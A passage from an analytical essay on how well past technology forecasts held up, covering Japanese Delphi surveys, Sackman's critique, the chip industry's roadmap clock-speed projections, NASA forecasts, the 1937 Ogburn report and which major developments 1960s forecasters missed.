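That figure is not comparable with the RAND study's 18%, because the Japanese panels gave credit for a topic however late it came. They often could not pinpoint the year it was achieved. Mullins's records allow a rough comparison on the same basis. Of the 61 forecasts by experts in that audit, nearly all from the RAND study, 22 (36%) had happened, whether on time or not. The rest of the gap probably comes from partial credit and from more modest topics, such as a national emergency ambulance network. The Japanese panels gave partial credit generously, for example in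 2009 to a topic on artificial intelligence that mimics the brain's thought processes.

According to Yokoo, the share of fully realised topics grows with time, but the unrealised share, about 30%, does not shrink. If most failures had just been late, the 1971 survey should have had far fewer unrealised topics after almost four decades than the 1992 survey. The comparison is loose because the topics changed between surveys, but it agrees with the RAND results, in which most of the failures were developments that had never arrived.

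Forecasts about health, life science, the environment and security had high success rates when partial successes were counted, and those about information technology were the most likely to come true in full. Forecasts about transport and energy did badly, as Albright had found for transport in the American list.

### Receding dates and early arrivals

For some topics, the forecast date moved later about as fast as time passed. In the 1977 survey, experts expected a way of preventing cancer from spreading through the body by 1993. In the surveys of 1982, 1987 and 1992, they still put it between 15 and 21 years ahead, and in the ninth survey they expected the technique by 2023 and general clinical use by 2032. The forecast date for traffic control systems that would keep whole cities moving smoothly also slipped, from 1983 to 2003. The experts had no measured rate of progress to extend in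 either case, so these are unrealised inventions.

Yokoo's closest example of a broken trend is solar cells made of amorphous silicon. Experts in the 1982 survey correctly expected practical cells to convert more than 8% of sunlight into electricity. Experts in the 1987 survey expected large cells of the same kind to exceed 20% by 1998, and those in the 1992 survey expected this by 2004, but it had not happened by 2009. The experts seem to have assumed that efficiency would keep improving at a pace this material could not sustain. The ninth survey kept the 20% target but no longer specified the material.

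The panels also found that some forecasts were too cautious. Between 20% and 30% of the topics with forecast dates later than the check had already come about, at least in part. In the fifth survey, life scientists had expected 46 topics to be realised after 2010, but by the end of 2009 the panels judged 29 of them fully or partially realised. In energy and space, only one or two topics came early. Yokoo suggests that life science experts habitually assumed that anything in their field must take a long time.

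### Why topics failed

The panels also recorded why topics had not come about. Technical problems were the most common reason overall, and their share grew with each survey. The table breaks down the reasons by field, with an example topic for each reason and the year the experts had expected it to come about.

| Reason | Where it mattered most | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | More than 75% of unrealised topics in medicine and health care | HIV vaccine, 2003 |
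| Cost | Energy, transport, construction, space and the sea; sometimes the main reason | Economic mining of the deep seabed, 2006 |
| Social obstacles | The 1971 and 1977 surveys, which had more social topics | Disposal of high-level nuclear waste, 2009 |
| Weak demand | The 1971 and 1977 surveys, and topics that experts had rated less important | Scrambled electronic newspapers sent by broadcast, 2001 |
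| A rival solution appeared | Electronics and above all communications | Worldwide ISDN, a digital telephone network, 2004 |

In the fourth and fifth surveys, the panels blamed rival solutions for around 30% of unrealised topics, though this figure seems to cover only electronics and communications. Examples include car navigation by fibre-optic gyrocompass and optical cards for storing books.

When a forecast fails because another technology filled the same need, an ordinary audit records the replacement. This is the closest such an audit comes to counting the developments that forecasters missed. The ISDN topic failed largely because the internet took over its purpose, and a car that finds its position by satellite doesn't need a fibre-optic gyrocompass.

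However, the count can be too high or too low. A rival technology wasn't missed if the same survey had also forecast it, and Yokoo notes that the surveys sometimes included incompatible technologies as alternatives. The count also leaves out any unforeseen technology that didn't compete with something on the list.

A rival technology can also serve a purpose that the experts had foreseen. In 1971 the Japanese experts expected a worldwide system for booking transport and hotels by 1980 and direct access to foreign databanks by 1987. Every survey included services of this kind, but the early ones did not mention the internet by name. An auditor would therefore credit the experts with anticipating the internet if judging by its uses, but not if judging by the technology.

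### Sackman's critique

By the early 1970s, organisations around the world had published hundreds of Delphi studies. In *Delphi Assessment* (1974), a RAND evaluation for the US Air Force, Sackman judged about 150 studies by professional standards for questionnaires and for experiments on people. He recommended that governments and companies stop using the conventional Delphi method until experiments had shown it to be sound.

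Sackman argued that Delphi organisers had no repeatable way of deciding who was an expert, and that in many cases experts and laypeople gave indistinguishable answers. He also criticised the vague questions, which gave ambiguous results, and the snap judgements respondents made on complex issues. He attributed the agreement that emerged to group suggestion, because respondents knew what the majority thought. He objected that the organisers then presented these opinions as systematic prediction without testing them against anything outside the questionnaire.

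Gordon and Helmer had already conceded some of this. They wrote that perhaps a majority of their questions were ambiguous, that panel membership had changed too much between rounds, and that less informed members had diluted the experts' answers. They also accepted that they had not pressed dissenters hard enough for reasons, so a correct outlying opinion could have been lost in the median. They regarded these as faults of one experiment that better organisers could reduce.

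One of their panellists raised a deeper objection, that a published forecast can change what happens, which would make any stated probability circular. Gordon and Helmer replied that a forecast can still be consistent with its own effects. Let *f*(*x*) be the probability of an event after someone announces that its probability is *x*. If *f* is continuous, there is at least one value *x*₀ for which *f*(*x*₀) = *x*₀, and a forecaster who announces that value will be right. For example, if warnings of war make governments more careful, so that *f*(*x*) = 0.3 − 0.5*x*, an announced risk of 20% produces a real risk of 20%. The argument shows that a consistent forecast can exist, but forecasters can't use it to find one because nobody knows *f*.

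Their main defence was that planners cannot avoid guessing about the distant future. Decisions about schools, cities and weapons already depend on somebody's intuition, and they thought the same objections applied even more strongly to less systematic ways of using intuition. RAND had also begun to test the method, and Dalkey's *The Delphi Method* (1969) described a series of experiments from 1968 on how well it forms group judgements. Sackman knew of Dalkey's work but still called the method scientifically unvalidated. He answered the practical argument by saying that low cost and convenience do not matter if the results are untrustworthy.

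The later checks support Sackman on accuracy. Mullins estimated that a random guess would pass the 30% test 21% of the time. The RAND panels' forecasts passed 18% of the time, which is no sign of skill, though the test may have been unfair to some of their forecasts. The checks also support his suspicion of consensus, since three-quarters of the science panel wrongly expected fusion power by 2000.

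Sackman's recommendation is weaker than his criticisms. He did not compare Delphi with other forecasting methods, and he acknowledged that he had suggested, but not proved, that most Delphi results were unreliable. Extrapolation could not have replaced the panels on subjects such as artificial life, because nobody had measurements to extend. Sackman wanted social scientists to design more rigorous questionnaires, which would have made the questions clearer and the samples better.

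Better questionnaires cannot supply knowledge that the respondents lack. Shortly before February 1997, Japanese experts answered a fairly clear question in the sixth survey about when scientists would be able to clone livestock from ordinary body cells. They forecast 2015. Dolly the sheep, cloned this way, had been born in Scotland in July 1996, but the scientists who made her had not yet told anyone outside their project.

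## Where did technology roadmaps fail?

People who write a technology roadmap can work to meet its forecasts, whereas most of the experts who answered Delphi surveys could do little to make theirs come true. The most ambitious example is the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), which set targets for computer chips up to fifteen years ahead. Its tables of dated numbers are easier to check than most forecasts.

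### How the chip industry wrote its roadmap

The ITRS grew out of the 1992 American roadmap, which Sandia later took as its model. According to ITRS (2001), the Semiconductor Industry Association coordinated national roadmaps in 1992, 1994 and 1997. Industry associations in Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan then joined the American one. More than 800 people contributed to the 2001 edition. A new edition came out every odd year, and the tables were adjusted in the years between.

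Each working group covered one part of chipmaking, such as lithography (printing circuit patterns with light), and filled in tables of the sizes, speeds and power levels that the industry would need each year. The groups coloured each cell white if manufacturers already had a solution and were improving it, yellow if manufacturers knew of one, and red if nobody knew of one. Engineers called the point where the tables turned red the "Red Brick Wall".

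ITRS's *Overview* (2013) calls the roadmap "not so much a forecasting exercise" as a guide to where research should focus. It warns readers not to treat red numbers as targets, and acknowledges that the roadmap was to some extent a self-fulfilling prophecy because companies compared their progress with it.

A chipmaker can't use a new generation of transistors until its suppliers have the right printing machines, materials and test equipment ready. A roadmap's shared date lets them all plan for the same year. It also shows each company how fast its rivals are likely to move, which gives it a reason to beat that date. Andrew Kahng, an engineer at the University of California, San Diego, who chaired the roadmap's design group, gave an example in *ITRS-2001 Overview* (2002). The 1994 edition had the smallest features shrinking to 0.7 times their previous width every three years, but chipmakers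 did it every two. Over six years, the plan implied features half as wide, and the industry made them about a third as wide. The 2001 edition forecast that memory chips would return to the slower pace, though Kahng added, "so we have said before".

The roadmap's figures for processor speed looked equally safe at the time. The 1999 edition projected that processors would reach 2.1 gigahertz (GHz), or 2.1 billion clock ticks a second, in 2001. Design & Reuse (2001) reported that manufacturers were reaching that speed.

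### Why smaller transistors stopped running faster

A transistor is a switch that charges or discharges a small capacitance *C* at a voltage *V* each time it switches, so its power use is proportional to *CV*²*f*, where *f* is the number of times it switches per second. In a 1974 paper, Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM set out Dennard scaling, which requires engineers to lower a transistor's voltage along with its dimensions. Kurzweil overlooked the approaching end of this relation.

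If engineers multiply every dimension of a transistor and its voltage by 0.7, its capacitance also falls to 0.7 of its old value, and it can switch about 1.4 times as fast. Its power falls to 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about half, of what it was. Its area also falls to 0.7², or about half, so the heat from each square millimetre of chip stays the same.

The rule works only if the voltage keeps falling. A transistor turns on when its control voltage passes a threshold, and if engineers lower the supply voltage without lowering the threshold, the transistor becomes slow. But a switched-off transistor still leaks a little current, and the leak grows roughly tenfold each time the threshold drops by a tenth of a volt. Dennard's paper had noted that this leakage does not scale. It was negligible for decades, but by about 2005 it had become a large part of a chip's power, and supply voltages stopped falling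 at about one volt. With a fixed voltage, the calculation becomes 0.7 × 1.4, or about 1. Each transistor uses as much power as before in half the area, so the heat per square millimetre doubles with every generation.

Chipmakers had already been exceeding what Dennard's rule allowed. According to ITRS's *System Drivers* (2001), clock speeds had doubled each generation instead of rising 1.4 times, while voltages had fallen only to 0.85 of their previous value. By the same rough sum (0.7 × 0.85² × 2), the heat per square millimetre was doubling each generation in the 1990s. Chips had started out cool enough to absorb the increase for a while. In 1999 Fred Pollack, who directed Intel's microprocessor research, showed a chart comparing the power density of processors with that of a hot plate, a nuclear reactor and a rocket nozzle (reproduced in Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies*,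 2014).

### The clock forecasts, edition by edition

Until 2000 the roadmap assumed that clock speed would double with every generation, which is about 41% a year if a generation takes two years. The 2001 edition dropped that assumption. Half of the past gain had come from faster transistors and the other half from pipelining, in which designers cut each instruction into shorter steps so that the clock can tick more often.

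According to the 2001 roadmap, pipelining could make clocks only about 1.6 times faster. A clock tick then lasted about 26 times as long as a basic circuit element takes to switch. The roadmap put the practical minimum at 14 to 16 times, because a processor needs that long to add two numbers or fetch data from its nearest memory. Once ticks reached that minimum, clocks could speed up only as fast as transistors did, or about 17% a year.

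Even so, the clock speeds in the 2001 edition's table rose from 1.7 GHz in 2001 to 11.5 GHz in 2010 and 28.8 GHz in 2016, an average of 21% a year. Others expected the old trend to continue. In April 2002 Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief technology officer, forecast 30 GHz by 2010. Intel had just released a 2.4 GHz processor, so speeds would have had to double about every 2.2 years.

ITRS's *System Drivers* (2005) made the clock-speed forecast more aggressive. It cut the assumed clock cycle from 16 gate delays to 12, which makes a clock a third faster with the same transistors. Intel had released a 3.8 GHz chip in November 2004, and clock speeds were about to stall.

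ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2007) finally lowered the whole frequency curve. Its projection starts at 4.7 GHz in 2007 and grows by about 8% a year, or at most 1.25 times per three-year generation, but still passes 10 GHz in 2018. The projection in ITRS's *System Drivers Abstract* (2013) starts at 5.5 GHz and grows by 4% a year, a rate carried over from the 2011 edition.

| Year | 2001 edition | 2007 edition | 2013 edition |
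|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 6.7 GHz | 4.7 GHz | |
| 2010 | 11.5 GHz | 5.9 GHz | |
| 2013 | 19.3 GHz | 7.3 GHz | 5.5 GHz |
| 2016 | 28.8 GHz | 9.2 GHz | 6.2 GHz |
| 2022 | | 14.3 GHz | 7.8 GHz |

The last two figures for the 2013 edition follow from its 4% rate. Clock speed doubled roughly every 18 months from the late 1980s to 2002, but that trend clearly broke. Semiconductor Engineering reported in 2014 that no standard commercial processor had doubled the 3.8 GHz that Intel reached ten years earlier. By 2024 the fastest desktop chips reached about 6 GHz in short bursts. The 2001 edition predicted part of the slowdown but still projected a speed for 2016 several times higher than any processor reached.

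### What the engineers knew

The semiconductor roadmap's design group foresaw the problem of heat. In the 2001 edition it wrote that chips built in the existing way would exceed the power limits of their packaging more than twentyfold by 2016, but it left the power limit out of the model that produced the clock speed forecasts. In 2005 it listed heat as a reason not to divide instructions into ever shorter steps, yet still forecast that clock speeds would rise as fast as transistor speeds.

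The group did not make total power a limit on clock speed until 2007. ITRS's *System Drivers* (2009) puts the limit at about 120 watts for a modern processor, because of the cost and reliability of packaging and cooling. So the group knew the physical cause of the break at least six years before including it in the forecast. In 2001 the group probably assumed that designers would solve the heat problem on schedule, as they had solved others. Kahng's summary of the 2001 edition listed a 25-fold improvement in power management as something the industry needed by 2016.

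The later figures were also chosen partly to encourage innovation, not just as best guesses. In *The ITRS Design Technology and System Drivers Roadmap*, a 2013 paper, Kahng recalled that real clock speeds were visibly flattening when the group chose 8% a year. The group felt that forecasting no growth would stall the innovation in devices and circuits that other chips needed. To reconcile 8% with a fixed power limit, it made what Kahng called a "magic" assumption that the share of transistors switching at any moment would fall by 5% a year.

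The roadmap committees have a partial defence because they were setting goals, but many people relied on their numbers as forecasts. Kahng noted that funding agencies used them to set research priorities and that academics cited them to justify their work. The 2013 committee itself considered the targets a reasonable guide to forecasting wherever manufacturers had a known solution.

The clock targets also did some harm. Transistor designers treated past clock trends as a requirement for future switching speed, and the 2001 roadmap acknowledged that this led to transistors with large leakage currents. When the design group lowered its clock forecast in 2007, the transistor group could lower its goal for yearly gains in switching speed from 17% to 13%, which made leakage easier to control. Companies could meet the roadmap's dates for smaller features by spending more on machines and research,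 but they could not meet its clock targets that way because customers would not pay to cool the chips.

### Forecasts that shrinking was about to end

While some engineers extended the clock trend too far, others kept announcing that transistors would soon stop shrinking.

| Predicted limit | Reason given | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 micrometre | Light could not print finer lines | Chipmakers passed it around 1990, still using light |
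| 100 nanometres, by 2005 or even 2003 | No known solutions for several requirements | Chipmakers were selling 90-nanometre chips by 2004 |
| 10 nanometres | Shorter transistors would leak too much | "10-nanometre" chips appeared, but transistor gates stayed longer than that |
| About 2024 | No room left for the electrical contacts | Shrinking slowed, but density kept rising |

The forecast that optical lithography would reach its limit at 1 micrometre was premature. Critics had called for its end in 1977, and others declared it dead in 1986, but manufacturers extended its use with better lenses and shorter wavelengths. Engineers presented its proposed replacement, extreme ultraviolet light, as the next big thing in 2002, but chipmakers did not use it in volume production until 2019.

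The 100-nanometre wall was closer to a warning than a forecast. The 1999 edition said it could stop progress by 2005, and the 2001 edition said the industry might reach it as early as 2003. Manufacturers got past it with new materials and techniques, such as straining the silicon so that current flows faster. According to the 2013 committee, the ITRS had laid the foundations for these techniques between 1998 and 2000. If the warning helped to direct that research, it would be unfair to count it as a plain error, just as it would be for the warnings about the year 2000 computer bug.

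Extrapolation also misled the pessimists. Around 2004, engineers often showed a chart in which the share of working chips fell with each new generation. People who extended that line expected manufacturing to become uneconomic, but yields at 28 nanometres turned out well. A speaker quoted by Semiconductor Engineering said the forecasters had not allowed for fewer defects per layer of the chip or slower growth in the number of layers.

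The 10-nanometre forecast is harder to score, because the names of chip generations no longer match any dimension on the chip. Chipmakers sold "10-nanometre" chips in the late 2010s and were selling "2-nanometre" chips by 2026. But the gate, the part of the transistor that switches the current, shrank more slowly. The 2001 and 2007 editions both forecast 9-nanometre gates for 2016. In 2017 engineers working on the roadmap's successor expected gate length to stop falling at around 12 nanometres. The pessimists were about right on gate length, and another of the roadmap's trends did not hold.

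Merritt (2017), in *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024*, reported that the same engineers expected traditional shrinking to end by about 2024, once the distance between neighbouring gates reached 24 nanometres. Gates in the "3-nanometre" chips that entered production in 2022 were still more than 40 nanometres apart, so gate spacing had begun to shrink more slowly well before the predicted limit. Chipmakers kept adding transistors by other means, including more compact circuit layouts and transistors built from stacked sheets of silicon. The engineers were too optimistic about gate spacing but roughly right that new devices and stacked chips would keep improving performance and cost.

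The older forecast that density would double with every generation had also failed, but less noticeably. According to the 2013 edition, the density of transistors in actual products had increased only 1.6-fold per generation since 2007, which gives a fourfold increase over three generations instead of an eightfold one. Shrinking had continued more slowly, so it was wrong to predict in 2007 either that it was about to end or that it would continue at the old rate.

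### What the roadmap left out

When clock speeds stalled, the chip industry responded mainly by putting several processors, or cores, on one chip. The roadmap had forecast this in 2001, starting with that year's generation of chips, and explained why multiple cores save power. Two cores running at half the speed and half the voltage do the same work as one at full speed and voltage, but each uses an eighth of the power, so together they use a quarter.

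Roadmaps overestimated how fast the number of cores on a chip would grow. They expected it to double with each generation, which would have taken chips from two cores in 2001 to 32 by 2013. The 2013 roadmap instead listed eight cores for a server chip and four for a desktop chip.

The roadmap's record on graphics processors is mixed. In 2001 it predicted that chips would include "helper engines" for graphics and other special tasks, and that conventional processors would face competition from more specialised hardware. It already included graphics chips, but it did not forecast that people would use them for general computing, which later made them the main hardware for training AI systems. Even in 2013, Kahng wrote that the roadmap's model of a processor, which consisted of cores and memory, did not account for the growth of other parts, including graphics cores.

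A roadmap's fixed categories make such omissions likely. The 2009 edition gave game consoles their own category, based on a design like IBM's Cell processor, and projected about 600 processing units on such a chip by 2024. The 2013 edition dropped the category, after console makers had moved to chips that combine conventional and graphics processors. An earlier projection had memory covering 94% of a typical chip by 2014, but designers found more uses for computing circuits than expected.

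Some new developments were outside the roadmap's scope. The 2013 committee described social networks as a "completely new and unexpected" market that cheap chips had helped to create. A table of line widths and voltages could not have included them. Nearly every entry in a roadmap continues a measured trend, so nearly every failure found there will be a trend that stopped or a limit predicted too early.

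### NASA's forecasts from the 1970s

NASA also forecast technology that it expected to fund. In one of its long-range forecasts from the 1970s, 19 of 28 items came true (68%), and in another, 15 of 37 did (41%). The combined rate was 52%, a little above the 45% that Albright's judges gave Kahn and Wiener, although differences in grading make the comparison rough.

Many of the failed items probably depended on cheap launches. In the 1970s NASA planned for the Space Shuttle to fly dozens of times a year, but it never flew more than nine times in one year. Any forecast that relied on frequent, inexpensive trips to orbit was bound to fail, even if the equipment to be launched was ready. These items are broken trends, like Kahn and Wiener's recoverable boosters.

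NASA also had less control than chipmakers over whether its forecasts came true. Chipmakers could pay for the next generation of factories with sales from the last one, while NASA needed money from Congress, and its budget had been shrinking since the mid-1960s.

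## Which major developments did nobody forecast?

To find a development that forecasters missed, someone has to start with what happened and check whether old forecasts mentioned it. Critics have long done this informally with a report the US government published in 1937.

### The 1937 report

The sociologist William Ogburn of the University of Chicago directed the National Resources Committee's *Technological trends and national policy, including the social implications of new inventions* (1937), a 388-page report printed by Congress. According to Time's *Whither Technology?*, President Franklin Roosevelt took the 450,000-word document on a weekend cruise down the Potomac.

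Ogburn's committee was more interested in how existing inventions would change society than in what inventors would make next. It chose thirteen for the government to watch: the mechanical cotton picker, air conditioning, plastics, the photoelectric cell, artificial fibres made from cellulose, synthetic rubber, prefabricated houses, television, facsimile transmission, the car trailer, petrol made from coal, aircraft that could climb and land steeply, and tray agriculture (growing crops without soil).

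Most of these became important. Air conditioning, plastics, synthetic rubber and television were ordinary parts of American life by the 1960s. The committee also asked whether workers displaced by the cotton picker would move in large numbers to northern and western cities, and after the war many did. Petrol from coal was the weakest choice, at least for the United States, and soilless farming stayed small.

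The committee thought governments had time to prepare for new inventions. It estimated that an average of about thirty years passed between an invention's early origins and its effects on society.

Later writers often complain that the report missed antibiotics, nuclear energy, radar, jet engines and computers. This is a fair criticism of its list of thirteen inventions, which includes none of the five. A passing mention elsewhere in the report would not change this, because the committee singled out the thirteen for planning. But some of these omissions are easier to excuse than others.

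| Omission | Position in mid-1937 | Could the committee have known? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy | Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence of nuclear fission only in December 1938 | No |
| Radar | Britain, Germany and the United States were testing working sets | No, because it was secret |
| Computers | Alan Turing had published a theory of a universal computing machine, and Konrad Zuse was building a mechanical computer in Berlin | Hardly, because no electronic computer existed |
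| Jet engine | Frank Whittle had held a published patent since the early 1930s and first ran an engine in April 1937 | Yes |
| Antibiotics | Alexander Fleming had described penicillin in 1929, but nobody had purified enough to treat patients | In part |

It would have been bold to forecast penicillin, but not to forecast drugs against bacterial infection in general, because doctors were already using sulfa drugs. These are synthetic and so not strictly antibiotics, but they serve much the same purpose. In December 1936 doctors had used one to treat Roosevelt's son for a dangerous throat infection.

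The war also sped up the development of some of these technologies. A National Academies study traces many of the technologies behind American postwar growth, including computers, nuclear power and semiconductors, to the Second World War or the cold war. Fewer than seven years passed between the discovery of fission and the bombing of Hiroshima, so the thirty-year average was no use as a warning. The jet engine is the only development the committee clearly overlooked, though it also partly overlooked drugs against infection.

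### Eight developments, 1967 to 2000

The forecasts of the 1960s are easier to check this way because they are lists. The table below shows whether eight developments that appeared between 1967 and 2000 were in the final lists of the 1964 Delphi study or in any of Kahn and Wiener's three lists. Kahn and Wiener listed 100 "very likely" innovations, 25 "less likely" ones, and ten "far-out" possibilities such as antigravity and interstellar travel.

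A development counts as *named* if a forecaster described the thing itself, *foreseen in function* if a forecaster described only what it would do for people and not what kind of thing would do it, and *absent* if no forecaster did either.

| Development | 1964 Delphi study | Kahn and Wiener, 1967 | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microprocessor (1971), a computer's processor on one chip | Absent | Personal electronic equipment for computing and data processing | Foreseen in function |
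| Personal computer (mid-1970s) | Absent | Home computers to "run" the household and communicate with the outside world | Named |
| Recombinant DNA (1972–73), joining genes from different organisms | Correction of hereditary defects by modifying genes | Extensive genetic control of plants and animals | Foreseen in function |
| Magnetic resonance imaging, or MRI (1973), pictures of soft tissue made with magnets and radio waves | Absent | Absent | Absent |
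| Public-key cryptography (1976), codes for people who have not first shared a secret key | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Polymerase chain reaction, or PCR (1983), which copies a piece of DNA millions of times | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| High-temperature superconductors (1986), which carry current without resistance at less extreme cold | Absent | Room-temperature superconductors, on the "less likely" list | Named |
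| World Wide Web (1989–91) | A central data store with wide access; newspapers printed in the home by remote facsimile | Shared computers available to homes; library material and mail sent by wire | Foreseen in function |

The forecasts name two of the eight developments, predict only the function of three others, and omit the remaining three. Coverage is therefore 25% if only named developments count and 62.5% if predicting the function is enough. The final Delphi lists alone name none of the eight and predict the function of two.

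Some of these marks need defending. Kay wrote that the Hudson Institute's forecasters had expected people to use a terminal connected to a central "mega computer" instead of owning a computer, and Rantanen also listed the personal computer among the omissions. Kahn and Wiener did expect homes and businesses to rent time on shared machines, but nine items later they also listed home computers, and a fair reading has to include that entry.

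Kahn and Wiener were too optimistic about superconductors. The materials discovered from 1986 still had to be kept very cold, and nobody had made one that worked at room temperature by 2000. The item still counts as a mention, because a reader of the list would have known that better superconductors might come. The table doesn't measure how large an advance the new materials were.

The web is a clearer case of forecasters predicting what a technology would do but not how it would work. The Delphi study's science panel expected a central data store that many people could consult between 1971 and 1983, and its automation panel expected newspapers printed at home between 1990 and 2010. People now use the web to read newspapers at home and consult vast stores of information, but it has no central store. Neither panel described a system in which anyone with a connected computer can publish a page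 and link it to pages on other people's machines.

PCR is the most debatable absence. Kahn and Wiener's list includes new biological and chemical methods of identifying people for police purposes, and forensic laboratories now use PCR for this, working from traces of blood or saliva. A generous judge could therefore count PCR as foreseen. It is marked absent because identification is only one of its uses, and nothing in the item suggests copying DNA.

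### How the choice of developments affects the result

The eight developments were chosen for this report, and other choices would give very different results. For example, Kahn and Wiener listed two-way pocket phones, cheap home video recording and automated banking systems. If mobile phones, home video recorders and electronic banking replaced MRI, public-key cryptography and PCR, five of the eight would be named, three foreseen in function and none absent, and coverage on the looser standard would be 100%.

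Suppose instead that the original list kept the three developments the forecasts missed but replaced the personal computer and superconductors with the CT scanner, which builds up cross-sections of the body from X-rays, and monoclonal antibodies, which laboratories produce in bulk to bind to a single target. Neither replacement appears in the lists of the 1960s. The forecasts would then have named none of the eight developments and foreseen the function of three, so coverage on the looser standard would fall to 3/8, or 37.5%.

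Including more consumer products raises the share of developments that were forecast, because futurists wrote mainly about what people would own and do, while including more laboratory techniques lowers it. A fair estimate would need a much longer list of developments, compiled by someone who had not read the forecasts.

### Whom the forecasters asked, and what they asked

The Delphi study's omissions partly reflect who took part. Gordon and Helmer classified the 82 respondents as 20 engineers, 17 physical scientists, 14 mathematicians and logicians, 12 economists, 9 social scientists, 5 writers, 4 operations analysts and a military officer. They had no category for biologists or physicians, although three of the eight developments (recombinant DNA, PCR and MRI) belong largely to biology or medicine. A broader panel might have reduced what the National Research Council would call communal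 ignorance.

Lack of imagination is a less likely explanation, because the respondents included the science-fiction writers Arthur C. Clarke and Isaac Asimov and the inventor of holography, Dennis Gabor. Nobody on the panels foresaw public-key cryptography, although Richard Hamming, a pioneer of error-correcting codes, also took part.

Gordon and Helmer knew that questions based on current technology would tend to exclude sudden advances. They tried to get around this by asking the science panel for breakthroughs that the world urgently needed, reasoning that necessity is the mother of invention.

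People who start from needs tend to describe functions, such as reliable weather forecasts or new organs for patients, without saying how to achieve them. That approach also fails when the need does not yet exist. Few people in 1963 needed to send a secret to a stranger's computer, because strangers' computers were not connected. Biologists had little use for millions of copies of a chosen stretch of DNA until the 1970s, when they became able to read and cut DNA easily.

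The organisers also discarded a good idea that the science panel did offer, the miniaturisation of electronics "to the molecular level". It was one of 22 items they cut from the panel's list of 49 after the second round. The automation panel's second questionnaire apparently included pocket-size high-speed computers, which are also missing from the final list. Gordon and Helmer explained that they had not pursued some questions that seemed relatively unimportant and on which the experts disagreed widely.

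One respondent to Gordon and Helmer's study thought it would fail because the future depends on "discoveries as yet unmade" and future inventions. Gordon and Helmer more or less agreed. They wrote at the start that they could not hope to uncover unexpected breakthroughs with such a study and had to concentrate on developments they could extrapolate from the present.

### Uses that inventors did not foresee

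Even the people who make a new device are often wrong about what it will be used for. *Uncertainty and Technological Change* (1996), by the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg, gives several examples, including the laser. Lawyers at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company, were at first unwilling to apply for a patent on the laser because they saw no possible relevance to telephones. Laser light sent through glass fibres later carried most long-distance calls.

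Rosenberg gives several reasons why such mistakes are normal. A new device usually works badly at first, so its early performance is a poor guide to its eventual uses. Its value often depends on other inventions that do not exist yet, as the laser's value to telephone companies depended on very clear glass fibre. Inventors also usually have a particular problem in mind, which draws attention away from other uses. Guglielmo Marconi, for example, developed radio to send messages between points that wires could not connect, such as ships at sea.

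According to Gooday's *Taking Apart the 'Roads Ahead'* (1998), mass radio broadcasting began more than two decades after Marconi's work of 1896, when military demand had fallen after the First World War and manufacturers needed new customers. Gooday found the same pattern with the telephone. Companies first sold it to businessmen as a talking telegraph, and people in Hungary and France used it to listen to opera. American telephone companies were irritated when women used it for everyday conversation, until they realised how profitable this was.

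The microwave oven is an example from military technology. According to a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, the defence contractor Raytheon sold it as the Radarange, after the radar technology it came from. Even a forecaster who knew every secret about radar in 1940 would have had no obvious reason to predict a new way of heating food.

Gooday asks who in the 1960s predicted that the computer might become a personal means of entertainment or communication. Kahn and Wiener did, at least for communication, but Gooday's larger point still holds because they did not foresee how it would happen. In Gooday's account, electronics manufacturers in the 1970s used a craze for programmable calculators to build a market for personal computers. Much later, even Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates had to revise a book about the future of computing a year after publishing it, because the internet had grown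 so quickly.

New technologies can also raise demand for old ones. As rail traffic grew, more goods had to reach the stations, and the number of horses in Britain did not peak until 1905, according to Andrew Odlyzko's essay *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*. Supporters and opponents of railways had both expected trains to replace horses. Odlyzko thinks the main difficulty in predicting technology is working out what people will want to do with it.

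### The case of miniaturisation

The microprocessor is the most instructive of the eight because forecasters had a measured trend that pointed toward it. In April 1965 Gordon Moore, then at Fairchild Semiconductor, wrote that the number of components on the most economical chip had doubled every year and would reach about 65,000 by 1975. At that rate, the number would grow from about 64 in 1965 to roughly 4,000 in 1971, the year Intel released the first commercial microprocessor, the 4004, which had about 2,300 transistors. Anyone who had extended Moore's trend would have found that a simple processor would soon fit on one chip.

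Most forecasters did not draw this conclusion, partly because the economics of computing favoured large machines. Engineers relied on Grosch's law, a rule of thumb that a computer's power rises with the square of its price. Suppose 100 people each have $20,000, enough to buy a small computer with one unit of computing power. If they pool their money, they can buy a $2 million machine, which costs 100 times as much and is therefore 10,000 times as powerful. Each person's share would be 100 units, so it made sense to expect people to share a central computer through terminals.

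The microprocessor overturned that reasoning. Once a whole processor fitted on a chip, manufacturers could make millions of copies cheaply, and the lowest price for a given amount of computing moved from the largest machines to the smallest. To predict this, a forecaster had to see that miniaturisation would change the best way to build a computer, not just make existing computers smaller. Moore hedged in 1965, predicting home computers or at least terminals connected to a central computer.

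Extrapolation also doesn't predict how people will use a technology. Intel designed the 4004 for a desk calculator, not to start a revolution in personal computing. The Japanese company Busicom had ordered a set of chips for the calculator, and Intel's engineers proposed a single programmable processor to simplify the design.

### Did the early forms already exist in 1967?

The best reply to all this is that the forecasters could have done much better by looking around them, because most of the technologies that mattered in 2000 already existed in some early form in 1967. Seven of the eight developments had a recognisable ancestor:

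- Engineers had been making integrated circuits since about 1960, and some laboratories had small computers that one person could use alone.
- Biologists knew the structure of DNA, and several groups isolated an enzyme that joins pieces of it in 1967.
- Arthur Kornberg had isolated an enzyme that copies DNA, on which PCR would depend, in the 1950s.
- Chemists had used nuclear magnetic resonance, the physical effect behind MRI, for about twenty years.
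- Physicists had known about superconductivity since 1911.
- Ted Nelson had coined the word "hypertext" for linked documents, and the US Defense Department was planning the computer network that became the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet.

Only public-key cryptography seems to have had no real precursor. James Ellis, who worked for British intelligence, thought of the principle around 1970, but his employers kept his work secret until 1997.

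This reply shows that very little in the reverse audit was unknowable in the way fission was in 1937. It also helps explain why Ogburn's committee did well with inventions that already existed. But an early form is easy to recognise only after the technology has succeeded. Gooday points out that the vast majority of technological innovations are soon forgotten, and a forecaster in 1967 would have had to choose from all of them.

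Kahn and Wiener's list shows how hard that choice was. Item 89 of the 100 innovations they thought very likely is the widespread use of improved fluid amplifiers, devices that control a strong jet of air or liquid with a weaker one and can perform logical operations without electronics. Like integrated circuits, these were fairly new and the subject of serious research, but integrated circuits have no item of their own on the list.

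## How often do measured trends break?

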